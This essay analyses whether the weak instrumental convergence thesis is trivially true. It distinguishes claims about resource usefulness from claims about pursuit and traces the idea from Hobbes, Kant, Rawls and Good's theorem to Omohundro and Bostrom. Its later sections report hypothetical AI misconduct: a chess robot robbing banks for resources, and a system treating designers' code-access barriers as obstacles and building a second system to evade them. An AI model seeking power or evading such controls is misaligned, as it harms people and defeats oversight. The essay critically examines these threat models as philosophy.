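# Is the weak instrumental convergence thesis trivially true?

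## What the weak thesis says and four ways to read it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would benefit from many of the same means. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to reason about machines whose aims nobody knows in advance. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, if one person saves money to see the pyramids and another to endow a chess club, their final goals are unrelated, but they share the instrumental goal of having money.

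The weak instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like this to the claim that certain means would help achieve most final goals. The usual candidates are survival, money, energy, computing power, information and keeping one's own goals unchanged. The strong thesis is that most capable agents would in fact seek such means, to a degree that endangers people. Arguments that advanced AI will disempower humanity by default tend to depend on something close to the strong thesis. Critics reply that the standard arguments support only the weak thesis, and some add that it is trivially true and so supports nothing.

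"Weak" and "strong" have no settled meaning in this literature. The philosopher David Thorstad comes nearest to the usage above in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that the case for catastrophe rests on a "strong version" of the thesis, and he ranks three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The weak thesis is roughly Goal Realization.

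In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws much the same distinction in different terms. The "convergent instrumental value thesis" is the claim that resources would be useful to have, and the "instrumental convergence thesis" is the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses the same names. Both philosophers are dividing a single sentence by Nick Bostrom, which moves from the claim that something is useful to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Other authors define convergence by usefulness alone. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls an action "convergently instrumental" if it helps with a range of objectives.

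"Weak" also has two technical senses that concern what an agent would choose, whereas the weak thesis concerns only what would help the agent. Gallow calls an act convergent in a "weak sense" if an agent with random desires has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. An act that such an agent picks a quarter of the time from a menu of five would qualify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) calls a ranking of situations "weakly" convergent if an agent with random goals, choosing between two of them, is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one.

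### Three complaints inside "trivial"

Someone who calls a claim trivial may mean that it is analytic (true by meaning or logic alone), that it is obvious, or that it is uninformative. A claim can have one of these properties and lack another.

If birthdays are independent and fall evenly across 365 days, the chance that at least two people in a group of 23 share one is just over a half. This conditional statement is analytic, since it follows from arithmetic and the meaning of probability, but hardly anyone guesses it, and it is very useful to a person taking bets. It is obvious that a city of a million people must bring in food, but this is not analytic, since people might have lived on sunlight, and it is useful to a general planning a siege. Now suppose that a courier firm last painted its office on a Tuesday. Nobody could deduce or guess that, and it doesn't help predict whether the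 firm's next letter will arrive on time. But a claim is uninformative only relative to a question, and the painting date might matter to the firm's landlord.

Writers on instrumental convergence have made or conceded all three complaints, often without distinguishing them. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is tautological that power is worth having. He concludes that the claim is then uninteresting too. Birthday candles that cost nothing would be worth having in the same sense, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. The step from "analytic" to "uninformative" works here, though not for the shared birthdays, because the tautology covers candles as well as power and so cannot single power out.

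Obviousness is a separate matter and depends on the audience. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, grant that their theorems "will seem trivial" to anyone who already found the idea intuitive, but they also cite people who found it preposterous. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary but denies that this makes them uninteresting. He compares them to Good's theorem, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Economists and philosophers still learn from that theorem, though information is almost never free.

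### Four readings, and a courier

A courier has to deliver a letter by noon, and wants nothing else. By bus, the chance of arriving on time is 0.95. With cash for a taxi it would be 0.99. But the cash machine is in the other direction, and after that detour the chance is 0.90, taxi included. (Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, use a similar case, in which one of two people heading for an airport has taxi money should the bus break down.)

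Four different claims about resources can pass under the name of the weak thesis:

- The dominance claim: an ideal agent that gains extra options at no cost can do at least as well as before.
- The usefulness claim: in a given environment, having more of a resource raises how well an agent could achieve most goals. This is the weak thesis proper.
- The worth-the-cost claim: for most goals, getting the resource is better than the alternatives once its costs are counted.
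- The pursuit claim: agents of a given kind will actually try to get the resource.

The list runs from the least committal claim to the most. Later claims don't always entail earlier ones, since a panicky courier might run for the cash even though the detour is a mistake. But each step down the list requires new evidence.

#### Dominance

The dominance claim has a one-line proof. Let $A$ be the set of options the agent had before and $B$ the set it has afterwards, and let $V(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves the agent's goal (on average, where the outcome is uncertain). If $B$ contains everything in $A$, then

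$$\max_{x \in B} V(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in A} V(x),$$

because the best option in $A$ is also in $B$. With cash already in hand, the courier can still take the bus, so the chance of success is the larger of 0.95 and 0.99. If a taxi strike cut the second figure to 0.40, the courier would ride the bus and be no worse off.

The proof uses no facts about cash, letters or cities, but it needs three conditions. First, getting and keeping the extra options must take no time, effort or resources; Gallow notes that a longer menu takes more deliberation. Second, the agent must choose without error, since a courier who would hail a taxi in gridlock is better off without cash. Third, other people must not react to the agent having the options. If thieves watch for couriers with cash, carrying it can leave the courier worse off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives an AI example in which others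 react: an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. None of these cases refutes the inequality. In the gridlock case, the agent fails to pick the maximum. Once thieves are watching, $B$ no longer contains the old option of riding the bus with nothing worth stealing.

The formula uses "at least as large", which allows a gain of exactly zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are "never detrimental", because they can only add freedom of action, and that they have positive value when the best strategy the agent could hope for includes an action that requires them. Tarsney similarly calls it trivial that, if one situation offers every prospect that another offers, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first. It takes some geometry to show that, if the first situation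 offers strictly more, one of the additional prospects is strictly best for some goals and remains so under small changes to those goals. An agent with random goals therefore has some positive chance of gaining, but that chance might be tiny, so this doesn't show that the agent would gain under most goals.

#### Usefulness

The usefulness claim compares having a resource with not having it, regardless of how the agent got it. For the courier's letter, the figures are 0.99 with taxi money and 0.95 without. One letter can't support a claim about most goals, so suppose the courier might have any one of a hundred errands around town, and taxi money helps with ninety of them by the same margin. The usefulness claim is then true for those errands in that town. On an island without taxis it is false, but the dominance claim is still true.

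According to Tarsney, almost every goal would benefit if the agent's new set of prospects extended beyond the old set in every direction. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might have this effect, but admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. In practice, whether another joule or dollar widens an agent's reach in every direction depends on facts about the environment.

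Whether the thesis is trivial also depends on how an author describes the resource. Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If "power" means whatever puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, the claim is true by definition, and the "almost" is unnecessary. If it means dollars, votes or computer chips, the claim needs evidence and has exceptions. Levinstein and Rushing observe that money is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and that the presidency of the United States, which helps with many goals, gets in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. An argument equivocates if it establishes that "power" in the first sense is useful and then draws conclusions about chips or territory.

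#### Worth the cost

This claim fails for the courier. Having the cash raises the chance of success by 0.04, but the detour to get it lowers that chance by 0.09, so the courier is 0.05 less likely to succeed by going for the cash than by taking the bus. If the same figures hold for all ninety errands, taxi money is useful for most errands but isn't worth fetching for any of them.

Gallow uses wealth as an example. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that agent to stop and hoard resources. In Levinstein and Rushing's version, a great mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million but may not be willing to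 spend a large part of her life earning it, even though her goal is the same in both cases.

The comparison also has to be with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get you there but is a poor strategy if another seller charges $400. The entry also argues that very general strategies are less likely to be beaten by an alternative. "Mine resources with pickaxes" has many rivals, but the best plan for making as many paperclips as possible probably involves acquiring more resources in some way. That seems right for goals that can always use more resources, but it doesn't help with a limited goal like the quart of milk.

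Whether acquiring resources is worthwhile also depends on the length of the task and the ability of the agent. Suppose the courier has more letters to deliver, wants as many as possible to arrive on time, and can draw enough cash for all of them in one detour. The detour lowers the chance that today's letter arrives on time by 0.05, but the cash raises the chance for each later letter by 0.04, so two later letters are enough to make up for the loss. Or suppose a faster courier could fetch the cash and still have a 0.97 chance of being on time. The detour would then be worthwhile for today's letter alone. Some people argue similarly that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with little drawback. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. The objection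 is strong for drawbacks such as guilt or boredom, but weaker for time and energy, because a more capable agent would presumably use less of them whatever it wanted.

#### Pursuit

The pursuit claim is about what agents do, so showing that something is useful to a goal is not enough to establish it. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether he is turning down something useful to his goals depends on how one counts them. If everything he cares about makes up one goal, the robbery would not serve that goal overall. If each aim counts separately, the robbery would serve several of them and he still would not do it. Defenders of a pursuit claim need to say which way they are counting.

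An agent also has to notice that the resource would help. According to Arbital, a program will not treat getting more computing power as a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and would achieve more with extra computing power, or unless training happens to reward that strategy. Thorstad flags a further assumption, that the agent has goals and acts on them. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky presents convergence as a logical property of the space of possible agents, not as a forecast of what happens in any particular laboratory.

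Even if a pursuit claim is true, it does not establish the strong thesis, which is also about degree. Thorstad, for example, very much hopes to receive his monthly salary, but far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and very few want to rule the world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues, about machines that resist shutdown, that the strong premises a catastrophe would require do not follow from weaker claims such as Bostrom's.

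### Why "most goals" needs a measure

Among a hundred goals, "most" means more than fifty. But there are infinitely many possible goals, and counting can't determine what "most" means for an infinite collection. For example, one in three whole numbers is a multiple of three when they are listed in the usual order, but two in three are when the same numbers are listed as 3, 6, 1, 9, 12, 2, 15, 18, 4 and so on. Gallow proves a related result, that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. So "most goals favour getting the money" has no definite meaning without a measure over goals, which is a rule for weighting them.

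The available measures differ considerably. Arbital proposes taking every program between 20 and 1000 bits long in some simple programming language, keeping those that could work as goals, and calling a strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90% of them. The number of bit-strings doubles with each added bit, so about half of the candidates have the full 1000 bits before the filtering, and counting them equally does not favour simple goals. Tarsney's results hold for every measure that meets three conditions. Swapping the values of any two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible goals may have probability zero, and goals on which all outcomes are equally good must have probability zero. Levinstein and Rushing start from an observer's actual expectations, on which an unknown agent probably wants calories or social status and probably does not want the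 Earth to contain a prime number of carbon atoms.

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict. Taxi money helps with ninety of the courier's hundred kinds of errand, but if the other ten kinds make up 60% of the jobs customers order, it does not help with most of the courier's work. A measure like Tarsney's represents ignorance about an agent's goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not hold for the goals of the systems they build.

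Bostrom's formulation also includes the phrase "a wide range of situations", which requires a separate measure over situations. Gallow says he knows a very natural way to distribute probabilities over desires, but no natural way to do so over the decisions an agent might face.

Once someone has fixed the environment, the resource and the measure, we can calculate whether the resource is useful, and the result is analytic in the same way as the shared birthdays example. Only the claim that real environments and agents resemble those in the calculation could still be false.

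There are several questions to ask anyone who asserts or dismisses the weak thesis. Do they describe the resource without mentioning goals, or do they define it as something useful? In what environment, and by what measure, does the resource help with most goals? What would the agent have to give up to get it, and what else could the agent do instead? Would the kinds of agent that people are building pursue it, and how far? If only the usefulness claim is secure, how much of the case for danger can it support?

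## Claims about all-purpose means before AI, 1651 to 1973

Philosophers, economists and statisticians argued about all-purpose means long before anyone applied the idea to machines. They were working on other problems, such as how to justify governments or place bets, but they had much of the same difficulty working out which claims were true by definition.

### Power by definition, and how to find the means

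In chapter 8 of *Leviathan* (1651), a defence of strong government, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes writes that riches, knowledge and honour are all kinds of power, and that the desire for any of them reduces to the desire for power. In chapter 10, he defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". An "apparent" good is whatever seems good to the man himself, so no discovery about the world could show that power is useless to the person who has it. AI researchers later defined power formally in a similar way.

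Because the definition includes the word "some", it is analytic that each power helps with at least one goal, but it doesn't follow that any particular power helps with most goals. For example, a key that opens a single cupboard is power on this definition, since it gets its owner one thing he wants.

Hobbes then lists which things are power, giving reasons and exceptions that a definition wouldn't need. Riches are power if their owner is generous, because generosity brings friends and servants. Otherwise they only expose him to envy. Nobility is power only in states that grant nobles privileges. The sciences are small powers, because few people can recognise scientific knowledge in others. An able general is worth much more in wartime than in peace. These are claims about what is useful in particular circumstances, and each could be false.

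Chapter 11 adds a pursuit claim, that all mankind has a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. Hobbes argues that even a man content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more. This argument depends on rivals who could take his power away, so it would not apply to a hermit with a safe supply of food. Hobbes also says that people who love ease, or who fear death and wounds, tend to obey a common power and look to it for protection. His case for government relies on both kinds of behaviour. The same goal, a secure life, can lead one person to gather power and another to submit to it, depending partly on whether there is a government worth submitting to.

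More than a century later, Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) explicitly separated the analytic part of such reasoning from the rest. Kant argues that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensably necessary means within his control, insofar as reason governs his actions. He calls this analytic because to will something as the effect of my own action is already to think of myself as acting to bring it about. Finding out which means are necessary requires synthetic propositions, which add something that the concepts alone don't contain. His example is dividing a line into two equal parts by drawing two arcs from its endpoints, a method nobody learns by reflecting on what it is to will something. But if I know that this is the only way, and I fully will the result, then I also will the drawing of the arcs.

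(Kant's "analytic" is narrower than the sense used for the shared birthdays above. He thought that mathematics was synthetic, so for him the birthday result would be synthetic too. On either usage, it is not analytic that a taxi gets letters across town faster than a bus.)

The same division applies to the claim that resources help with most goals. It is analytic that a rational agent who wants an end, and knows that money is the only way to it, will either try to get money or give up the end. The further claim that money is the only way to most ends is not analytic, and a great many ends can be reached without it, as when the courier could take the bus. Kant's principle covers only means that one cannot do without. Money, energy and information are usually just helpful, and the principle does not imply that a rational agent wills every helpful means. Kant also notes that we can always be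 rid of this kind of precept by dropping the aim, so someone who learns that only a fortune would buy the house on the hill may stop wanting the house.

Kant also discusses means that serve unknown ends. He says parents can't tell what their children will one day want, so they have them learn many skills that would serve all kinds of ends. This is the usefulness claim applied to education. He notes that a physician and a poisoner both follow sound precepts, given their aims, and complains that parents are so keen on skills that they neglect to teach children which ends are worth having. Later in the book he makes a much stronger claim, that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all his faculties because they are serviceable for all kinds of possible aims. That doesn't follow from the analytic principle, since someone with few, modest aims could achieve them with most of his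 faculties undeveloped.

Kant thinks every human being wants happiness, but he doubts that the usual means to it are reliable. Wealth may bring worry and envy. Knowledge may only reveal evils that nobody can avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. Even health is doubtful, since bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses. A person would have to be omniscient to know for certain what would make him happy. Kant is left with advice from experience, such as to be frugal and polite, which promotes welfare on average. Claims that money helps with most goals seem to have the same status.

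### Information that costs nothing

Information is another commonly proposed all-purpose means. Good's theorem, to which Tarsney compares his own results, shows that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer to bet on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) lists several people who reached the result earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

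Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins $1 if a horse called Red Rum wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. A tipster offers you a free forecast. If he is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and you put the horse's chances at 0.8 when he forecasts a win and 0.1 when he forecasts a loss, then the overall chance is 0.45. Without the tip, betting has an expected return of $0.45 − $0.55 = −$0.10, so you don't bet, and you get nothing. With the tip, you bet only when he forecasts a win, and the expected return is then $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. He forecasts a win half the time, so listening is worth $0.30.

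The general proof has the same structure. Let $f(j,k)$ be the expected value of act $j$ if the observation turns out to be $k$, multiplied by the probability of $k$. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each possible observation, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. This is the dominance claim applied to plans, since the agent on the left could still pick the same act every time. Listening to the tipster adds the plan "bet only if he forecasts a win" to the plans of always betting and never betting. But if his forecasts only moved the horse's chances between 0.42 and 0.48, you would never bet, and listening would be worth nothing.

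The theorem has several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow set out:

- The observation is free in every respect, including time and missed opportunities. If the tip cost $0.40, you would expect to lose $0.10 by buying it.
- The agent maximises expected utility, and it responds to evidence by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities that it already assigned on the supposition of that evidence.
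- Making the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of the available acts depends.
- The possible observations don't overlap, and exactly one of them will occur.

The result also holds only in expectation. The tipster may forecast a win for a horse that loses, leaving you a dollar worse off than if you hadn't listened.

Ahmed and Salow deny that the theorem is a platitude, though it sounds like one with all these conditions in place. Imagine an unmarked clock face with a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. You can only judge its position to within one place, so if it points to 53, your evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. You can buy either of two 60-cent tickets, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, you think each has a one-half chance of paying, so both are bad buys. Suppose you look and the hand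 is at 53. Two of the three positions left open are even, so the "even" ticket seems to be worth about 67 cents, and you buy it. But 53 is odd, and you lose your 60 cents. You lose wherever the hand points, because an odd number's neighbours are even and an even number's are odd. You know this in advance, so you should refuse to look, even for free.

The case breaks the assumption that the possible observations don't overlap. One might object that you could work out the exact position from the range, since only 53 would give you the range from 52 to 54. Ahmed and Salow reply that you would have to know exactly what your evidence is, and you can't learn that from a glance at an unmarked clock. They accept that philosophers disagree about this, but argue that if the theorem depends on a disputed account of perception, it can't be a platitude. That seems right about whether the theorem is obvious.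 The inequality still holds, but it may not apply to creatures who see clocks the way we do.

In another counterexample, from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, you can look out of a window before choosing one of two boxes, and someone has already predicted whether you will look. If she predicted that you wouldn't, the white box contains $2 and the black box nothing. If she predicted that you would, the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing. You think the two predictions are equally likely, so the white box has an expected payoff of $1 and the black box $0.50. But looking would convince you that she had predicted it, and you would then take the black box, which is the worse choice by your present estimate. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, so you would prefer not to look.

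Some people would answer that looking wasn't really free. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes this as lore among Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities that change with evidence. According to the lore, apparent exceptions to Good's principle always involve a hidden cost of learning. This diagnosis is helpful if the cost is something we could identify beforehand, such as time. But if "hidden cost" just means whatever made the agent worse off, no case could count against the principle, and "free information never hurts" would be true by definition, as "power is useful" is for Hobbes.

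### When fewer options are better

In bargaining, the other side reacts to what you are able to do, whereas a racehorse doesn't run any slower because you listened to a tip. The economist Thomas Schelling made this reaction a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His idea was that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, so that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalls that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a well-known book on game theory, though not the book itself.

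People can bind themselves by making a bet with a third party. Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $10,000 to its owner, both know this, and they would normally settle on $15,000. Before they meet, the buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party $9,000 if he pays more than $12,000 for the car. He shows the contract to the seller and offers $12,000.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the contract | Buyer's gain with the contract | Seller's gain |
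|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $15,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 | $5,000 |
| Sale at $12,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The contract leaves the buyer no better off in any row, and $9,000 worse off in the first. But it also makes him prefer walking away to paying more than $12,000. The seller can see this, and $2,000 is better than nothing, so she accepts. The buyer gains $3,000 by making one of his options worse.

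The trick works only if the seller sees the contract, believes that the third party would enforce it, and has not already made a conflicting commitment. If she had already promised to forfeit $6,000 for selling below $15,000, there would be no sale and both would get nothing.

People can benefit from losing an option even if they didn't choose to lose it. This matters because the buyer's case could be described as a victory for having more options, since he had the option of signing the contract, which other buyers may lack. That description doesn't cover involuntary losses. Suppose a kidnapper would expect $100,000 from a family that can pay, and thinks the risk of prison is as bad as losing $20,000. He goes ahead. If a court is sure to freeze the family's bank accounts after any kidnapping, he expects no ransom and stays away. The family never asked for the rule and has one option fewer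 because of it, but is safer. If the kidnapper would have acted the same way whether or not the family could pay, the ability to pay could only have helped them.

Schelling also noticed how easily someone could make the opposite view unfalsifiable. In the chapter on bargaining, he grants that the powerful and the skilful have the advantage, if those words mean only that they win. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) tells a story that bears on whether such ideas are too obvious to be worth stating. A scholar who had spent a career on class struggle and nuclear strategy confessed to learning from the book that conflict and common interest can be parts of a single structure. Schelling had thought this so rudimentary that he "hadn't even known it wasn't obvious".

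### Things wanted whatever else one wants

All-purpose means are central to the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their position in it, their talents, or what they would want out of life. To give these people a basis for preferring one arrangement to another, Rawls lists primary goods, which he supposes a rational person wants whatever else that person wants. These are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

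Rawls recognized that some people, once they learned who they were, might not want more of these goods, for religious or other reasons. He thought it was still rational to choose as if they did, since nobody has to accept more than he wishes. A monk with a right to an income, for example, can give it away. This is the dominance claim in a new setting.

Two critics replied in 1973. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, argued that the preference for more primary goods is not neutral between views of the good life. Her counterexample is a socialist who finds a good life in developing himself through his work and believes that wealth beyond a certain minimum would get in the way. Thomas Nagel, in a review of Rawls's book, argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good, because they suit individual plans of life fairly well but are less useful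 to people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society or under certain economic relations.

These objections challenge different claims. Suppose that doubling a person's income raises an art collector's chance of living the life she wants from 0.5 to 0.8, and a village priest's from 0.5 to 0.52. Income is useful to both of them, so the usefulness claim still holds. But a society that measures everyone's share by income favours the collector, which is the unfairness Nagel had in mind. Schwartz's socialist is a problem for the usefulness claim itself, because the extra wealth harms him.

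The socialist could solve his problem by giving the money away, like the monk, if his only worry is that he would be tempted to spend it. But suppose that he wants to live in a village where everyone works the same land and nobody has enough money to leave. If all his neighbours become richer, some of them will buy their own fields and the village he wanted will no longer exist, even if he refuses his own share. The dominance claim covers only the case where one person has more resources and everyone else's holdings stay the same. Even if having more is good for each person in that case, it may not be good for each person that everyone has more.

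The critics showed that Rawls's original claim was not analytic. The idea of a rational person doesn't rule out a socialist of this kind, and one such person is enough to refute a claim about what people want "whatever else" they want. The weaker claim that most people want primary goods is very plausible for modern societies, but it is empirical, and the people in Rawls's thought experiment could not have relied on it much. He gave them almost no basis for estimating how likely they were to end up with one view of life or another, so they had no measure over goals.

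In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) admits that the first version was ambiguous about whether something is a primary good because of natural facts about human psychology alone, or also because of a moral conception of the person. He settled on the latter. Primary goods became the things that people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate with one another over a complete life. These citizens have an interest in exercising two capacities, one for a sense of justice and the other for forming, revising and pursuing a view of the good. Rawls had already developed this account in papers such as "Social unity and primary goods" (1982), published in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*.

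The revision deals with the case of the socialist, since a person may need something as a citizen, such as the vote, without wanting it. It doesn't make the whole list true by definition, because how much income people need to exercise the two capacities still depends on facts about their economy. But the claim no longer covers every rational agent, and anyone who rejects Rawls's ideal of citizenship can reject the list too. The narrower claim was enough for Rawls, who wanted a standard for comparing what citizens have, which doesn't have to predict what anybody will do. Somebody who wants to predict the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals can't revise the claim in the same way, because what a citizen ought to have doesn't show what such an agent wants.

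## Omohundro, Bostrom and the coffee-robot dispute, 2008 to 2019

Rawls could defend his list by appealing to what citizens ought to have, but that doesn't help predict what a machine will do. From 2008 onwards, a few AI researchers and philosophers tried to derive such a prediction from the idea of rational action. They also needed other premises, and much of the dispute is about those premises.

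### A robot that cares only about chess

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) on his website and published it in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. His usual example is a robot that cares only about chess.

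He assumes very little about how the robot works. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk at the conference, an intelligent system is anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system will try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps with its goal from then on.
2. Part of improving itself is removing inconsistencies in its preferences, since these waste resources and let others exploit it.
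3. A system without such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. For almost all goals, having more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) allows a system to achieve more. So it will want to acquire them, and it has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in the process.

Omohundro illustrates the second step with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each flight costs $100, the traveller can fly from Memphis to Chicago, on to New York and back to Memphis, preferring each city to the last, and be back where he started, $300 poorer. Competitors in markets and in nature tend to remove weaknesses like this by exploiting them. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to go further and look for all of its own weaknesses that anyone might ever exploit, provided the search doesn't take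 too many resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that the pressure is so general. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out.

The second step is also somewhat circular. Omohundro says a system is exploited if it loses resources without any compensating benefit by its own values. But losing $300 matters only to a traveller who has some use for $300. The argument that agents will become consistent is therefore most convincing for agents that already have a use for resources, which the fourth step is supposed to establish.

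Even if we grant the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow. A perfectly consistent agent might want only that a certain empty room stay empty, because expected utility theory constrains how an agent weighs outcomes but not which outcomes it values. The premise about "almost all goals" is the usefulness claim, and it depends on physics and on what goals there are. It is very plausible, since most things anyone could want done take matter and energy, but it doesn't follow from rationality alone.

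Omohundro also moves quickly from the claim that having resources is useful to the claim that a rational system will try to get them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he writes that most goals require resources and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, so a rational system will develop subgoals of acquiring them. The chess robot could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to rob banks.

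Suppose that the robot expects to win 1,000 games over its lifetime, and that tutors would raise this to 1,050. If a robbery carries a 10% risk that the police unplug the robot for good, robbing the bank gives it 0.9 × 1,050 = 945 expected wins, so it should not rob the bank. If the risk is only 2%, robbing the bank gives it 1,029 expected wins, so it should. Omohundro is right that nothing in the robot's goal counts against robbery as such. But whether the robot robs the bank depends on how much tutors would help and how likely the police are to unplug it, and he himself recommends building legal and enforcement structures for machines like those that restrain people.

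### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This might seem to make the claim untestable, because whenever an advanced AI system does not seek resources, a defender can say that something must have counteracted the drive.

Omohundro's claim is like the claim that a car parked on a hill will roll down unless something holds it. If the car stays put and the speaker says only that something must be holding it, the claim has no content. If the speaker lists beforehand what could hold a car, such as a handbrake or a brick behind the wheel, we can check for those and see whether the car rolls. So we need to know what Omohundro would list as counteracting an AI's drives.

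The word "explicitly" suggests that the list contains only deliberate measures, such as a term in the machine's goal that penalises theft. On that reading, the claim is testable but has counterexamples. Gallow, for example, imagines a milk-carrying agent that passes up resources only because it is in a hurry, though nobody gave it an aversion to hoarding them. We could add hurry to the list, along with resources that are hard to acquire, strong rivals and easily satisfied goals. But then the claim comes close to saying that an agent will seek resources if doing so serves its goal better than anything else it could do.

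Omohundro seems happy with a conditional claim. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he restates each drive as an if-then sentence. For example, if a player wants to play good chess, and more resources would improve its game, then it should try to acquire them. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this reasoning, but that some members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

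The nephew may have agreed too quickly. Cash would help the courier, but the courier shouldn't go and fetch it, so the sentence about resources is false as worded. The condition should be that *getting* the resources would help more than the alternatives would. The sentence about copying comes closer, since it applies when you can play more chess *by making* copies of yourself. With that repair, the conditional is analytic, given that "should" means "would best serve your goal". No experiment could refute it, which is no more a defect here than in the result about shared birthdays.

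Omohundro makes two other claims that could be false. The first is that the if-clause is true of most machines people will build. He says that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, and that exceptions, such as the goal of turning yourself off, are "perverse" and don't matter for most real systems. The second is that drives are hard to counteract. In the 2008 talk, he predicted that a system whose designers block access to its own code will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build a second system to do the forbidden computation. This is a prediction about capable machines, and it doesn't follow from any definition of "drive".

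### Two claims joined by "implying"

Bostrom regards Omohundro's papers as pioneering, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

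Bostrom states the thesis as two claims joined by the word "implying". The first, the usefulness claim, is that attaining any of several things would increase the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, the pursuit claim, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

Getting from the first half to the second takes at least three more premises:

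- The agents notice that the thing would help. Bostrom supplies this premise by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what is useful to them.
- Getting the thing is better than the alternatives. The first half doesn't establish this, because it compares having the thing with not having it.
- The agents that actually come to exist have goals for which the first two points hold. A wide range of possible goals might favour computing power even if most developers happened to build machines with the other goals.

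So the first half doesn't logically entail the second. If "implying" only means giving us some reason to expect the second half, the inference is reasonable, but it isn't trivial, because any of the three premises could be false.

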